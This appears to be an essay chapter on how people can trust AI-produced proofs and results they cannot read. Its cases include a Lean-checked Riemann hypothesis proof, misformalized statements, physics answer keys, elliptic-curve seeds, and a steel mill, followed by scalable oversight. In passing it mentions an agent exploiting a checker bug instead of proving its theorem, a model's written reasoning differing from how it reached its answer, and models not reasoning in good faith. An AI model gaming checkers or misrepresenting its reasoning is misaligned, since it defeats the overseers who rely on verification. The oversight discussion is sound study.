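The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, and came without a readable paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading the code at five seconds a line would take one person nearly 12 years of full-time work.

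*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if a fixed rule allows it. It will accept *a* = *c* from *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, but it has no rule for "clearly" or "by a similar argument".

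A proof assistant's kernel checks every step of a proof without using any information about how the step was found, so a proof found by a non-human strategy is no harder to check than a student's proof of the same length. If the kernel is reliable, it will catch a flawed step that the judge of a debate might miss in a long argument.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), announced that they had full confidence in the proof. They had worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

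1. **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement, or only something similar?** Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
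4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the Mathlib statement the year before the proof, so the AI system could not have chosen an easier one to prove.

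The validity check required several programs because proof checkers can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found a number of these bugs in 2026, after AI models became good at looking for them. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. He built a new checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem. This guarantee relies on standard set theory, which mathematicians already depend on. His checker was one of two of this kind that accepted Alpöge's proof.

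On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres reports that another expert had been reading the draft for months, and that people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours of its posting. Mathematicians had a firm verdict on Alpöge's proof first, even though they couldn't read it and could read Masullo's.

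### What the checker leaves to people

A proof checker cannot determine whether a formal statement is the one people had in mind. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. Stating it in Lean for all "natural numbers" looks right, but in Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still accept it as well-formed. The mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement, but a misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous.

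Reading a theorem's statement usually takes much less work than reading its proof, but it can still take a lot. The Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, currently takes more than 10,000 lines to state on top of what is already in Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of a very long theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it.

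Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that its main theorem had been checked. Three of the papers that came without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error.

A readable proof may also differ from the one that the computer checked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a major problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the two do not correspond. They also argue that translating faithfully into formal language is in general harder than problems no program can solve, though this worst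 case may not apply to ordinary papers. The mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem that Lean checked, but someone who studies the written proof may be learning a different argument that Lean never checked. Similarly, a model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer.

### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians had a similar argument after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, too many for anyone to check by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof had always been something a mathematician could read through and confirm. He argued that accepting this one meant letting a kind of experiment into mathematics.

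Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who begins by publishing ordinary proofs. Later he reports only that he has checked a result and that the proof is too long to print. His colleagues can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but they trust him and record the theorems under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, but differed in how much evidence people had that the computer was reliable. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he too calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

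The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if she could never know all this, given the kind of creature she is. Some non-human strategies would be essentially opaque to humans, such as one with too many steps to follow in a human lifetime.

Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified if the process behind it reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't inspect that process. Goldman, who asked how novices can choose between experts, is one of the best-known defenders of this view. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations, arguing that people can reasonably trust an opaque simulation if, for example, they have tested it against known results and similar methods have worked well before.

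This reply is convincing for formal proofs because people can establish the checker's reliability separately from that of the system that wrote the proof. This is more like trusting Thompson's tablebase because they understand how it was built than trusting a chess engine because of its results. A bare answer from an AI model has no such support. A reliabilist can point to the model's record, but KataGo's record was excellent until somebody built an opponent that beat it by playing differently.

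It is too early to tell whether the Riemann proof will remain opaque. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them. A readable proof about an equation for frictionless fluids came first, a new Navier–Stokes proof that was readable but needed professional rewriting came second, and the Riemann proof came last. Tao expects the digestion to take some time, and Torres reports that Aaronson expects it to take years. But the mathematics in the Riemann proof seems familiar, as Torres also reports a number theorist's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

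*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide made by readers of the proof, divides the argument into 14 components. The hard part is an estimate of certain sums over prime numbers. The rest of the argument deduces the hypothesis from that estimate by showing that a zero of the zeta function that violated the hypothesis would make the sums too large. The readers had a computer check this deduction separately, assuming the estimate. A mathematician can therefore study why the deduction works while taking the estimate on trust.

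*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding, and proposes giving good explanations the kind of credit that new proofs have received. An overseer can do without the explanation if she only needs to know whether a theorem is true. But a checked proof is evidence about one theorem, so she will need more if she wants to know what else the same system will get right.

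### Physics answers and cryptographic seeds

Most scientific work has no equivalent of Lean. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical calculation would take a leading expert about a day or less. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

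People could settle these disagreements by rechecking the work, because the calculations were well defined. Someone who trusted the answer key would have underestimated the model, and training the model on that key would have rewarded it for reproducing human errors. Any mistake the model and the experts shared would have gone unnoticed.

Some answers are hard to find, but anyone with the right skills can confirm them. Widely used cryptographic standards rely on mathematical curves generated from "seed" numbers, which the US National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds to create a secret weakness. An employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but people who searched for it found nothing. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had traced the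 seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and confirmed it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

A person can check this without following the model's search, by running the generator and comparing its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a trillion trillion random guesses would have less than one chance in a trillion trillion of matching a particular seed. The discovery makes a secret weakness much less plausible, but ruling one out still takes some judgement, because the match proves only where the seeds came from. Somebody could in principle have run the generator many times and kept a convenient result.

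### The steel mill

The operators at the Hoogovens steel mill could not check the computer's output with a proof checker or against a published number. At first they wanted to override it when it was right, and later they failed to override its mistakes.

The operators were too suspicious at first and too trusting later, and both mistakes can follow from the lack of a check. Suppose the computer mishandles one slab in 1,000, and the line looks strange to the operators on 50 of them, including that one. If they intervene all 50 times, 49 of the interventions will be unnecessary. If they never intervene, they will be right about 999 slabs but miss the only one that needed them. They will learn not to intervene, because nearly all the feedback they get is about false alarms.

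Closer attention would have solved this only if it helped the operators tell the faulty slab from the other 49. They also had to decide while the steel was moving. A mathematician can wait a month before accepting a proof and do little harm, but an operator who waits has in effect approved what the machine is doing. Van Emden and Vellino report that Michie thought such failures were typical of programs written only for performance. We can't tell from one story how often this kind of supervision fails, but many uses of AI agents resemble the mill more than they resemble mathematics.

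### Science as a model for oversight

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has offered a more hopeful comparison between scalable oversight and science. Scalable oversight is meant to reward AI systems for producing truths that no person can yet verify, and science has repeatedly arrived at truths that nobody could verify at the start. He suggests asking how scientists did this and training models in similar ways.

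Part of his answer is that people can check the consequences of ideas. In 1919 few astronomers could follow the mathematics of Einstein's general relativity, but they could photograph stars near the sun during an eclipse. The theory predicted that the sun's gravity would shift the starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice the Newtonian figure, and the measurements favoured Einstein. Developers already train models on checkable outcomes when they reward code that passes its tests.

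Some fields progress for long periods without new experiments, so Hubinger doesn't think outcomes fully explain progress. He is sceptical of peer review, because scientists who try to impress reviewers can drift towards results that look significant but don't hold up. He has the same doubt about debate, because it trains debaters to satisfy a judge. He has more faith in researchers who care about a problem, work on it for years and share what they find. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to let it think for a long time and then train it on its conclusions. But this works only if the model is reasoning in good faith, which is one of the things an overseer needs to find out.

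The comparison is weakest when outcomes arrive late. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until evidence from the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s. Science could tolerate being wrong for that long. But if an AI developer releases a new model every six months and wants to reward advice on pension reform by its effects after 20 years, 40 generations of models will have appeared before the first result comes in.

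Hubinger also likes something like a market, in which investors pay for an idea before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Developers could train models to make accurate forecasts, then reward other models for ideas that change those forecasts. This would bring the reward forward by years. But developers can test the forecaster only on questions that have already been settled, and its accuracy on next month's prices may be a poor guide to its accuracy on pensions in 2046. It might also learn to predict what people will eventually believe, which will match the truth only if people eventually discover it.

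Disputed outcomes are harder still, because waiting doesn't settle them. Economists disagree about the effects of policies from decades ago, partly because nobody can rerun a country's history without those policies. People may also agree on what happened but not on whether it was good. No forecast can resolve this, so somebody has to choose what the forecaster should predict, and a system trained on that choice will reproduce any mistake in it.

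Some outcomes are clear but come too late to be useful. The decisive test of whether an AI system will behave well once it has the power to do irreversible harm is to give it that power. Scientists can learn from a failed experiment because they can usually run another, but a failure in this test could do harm that cannot be undone.
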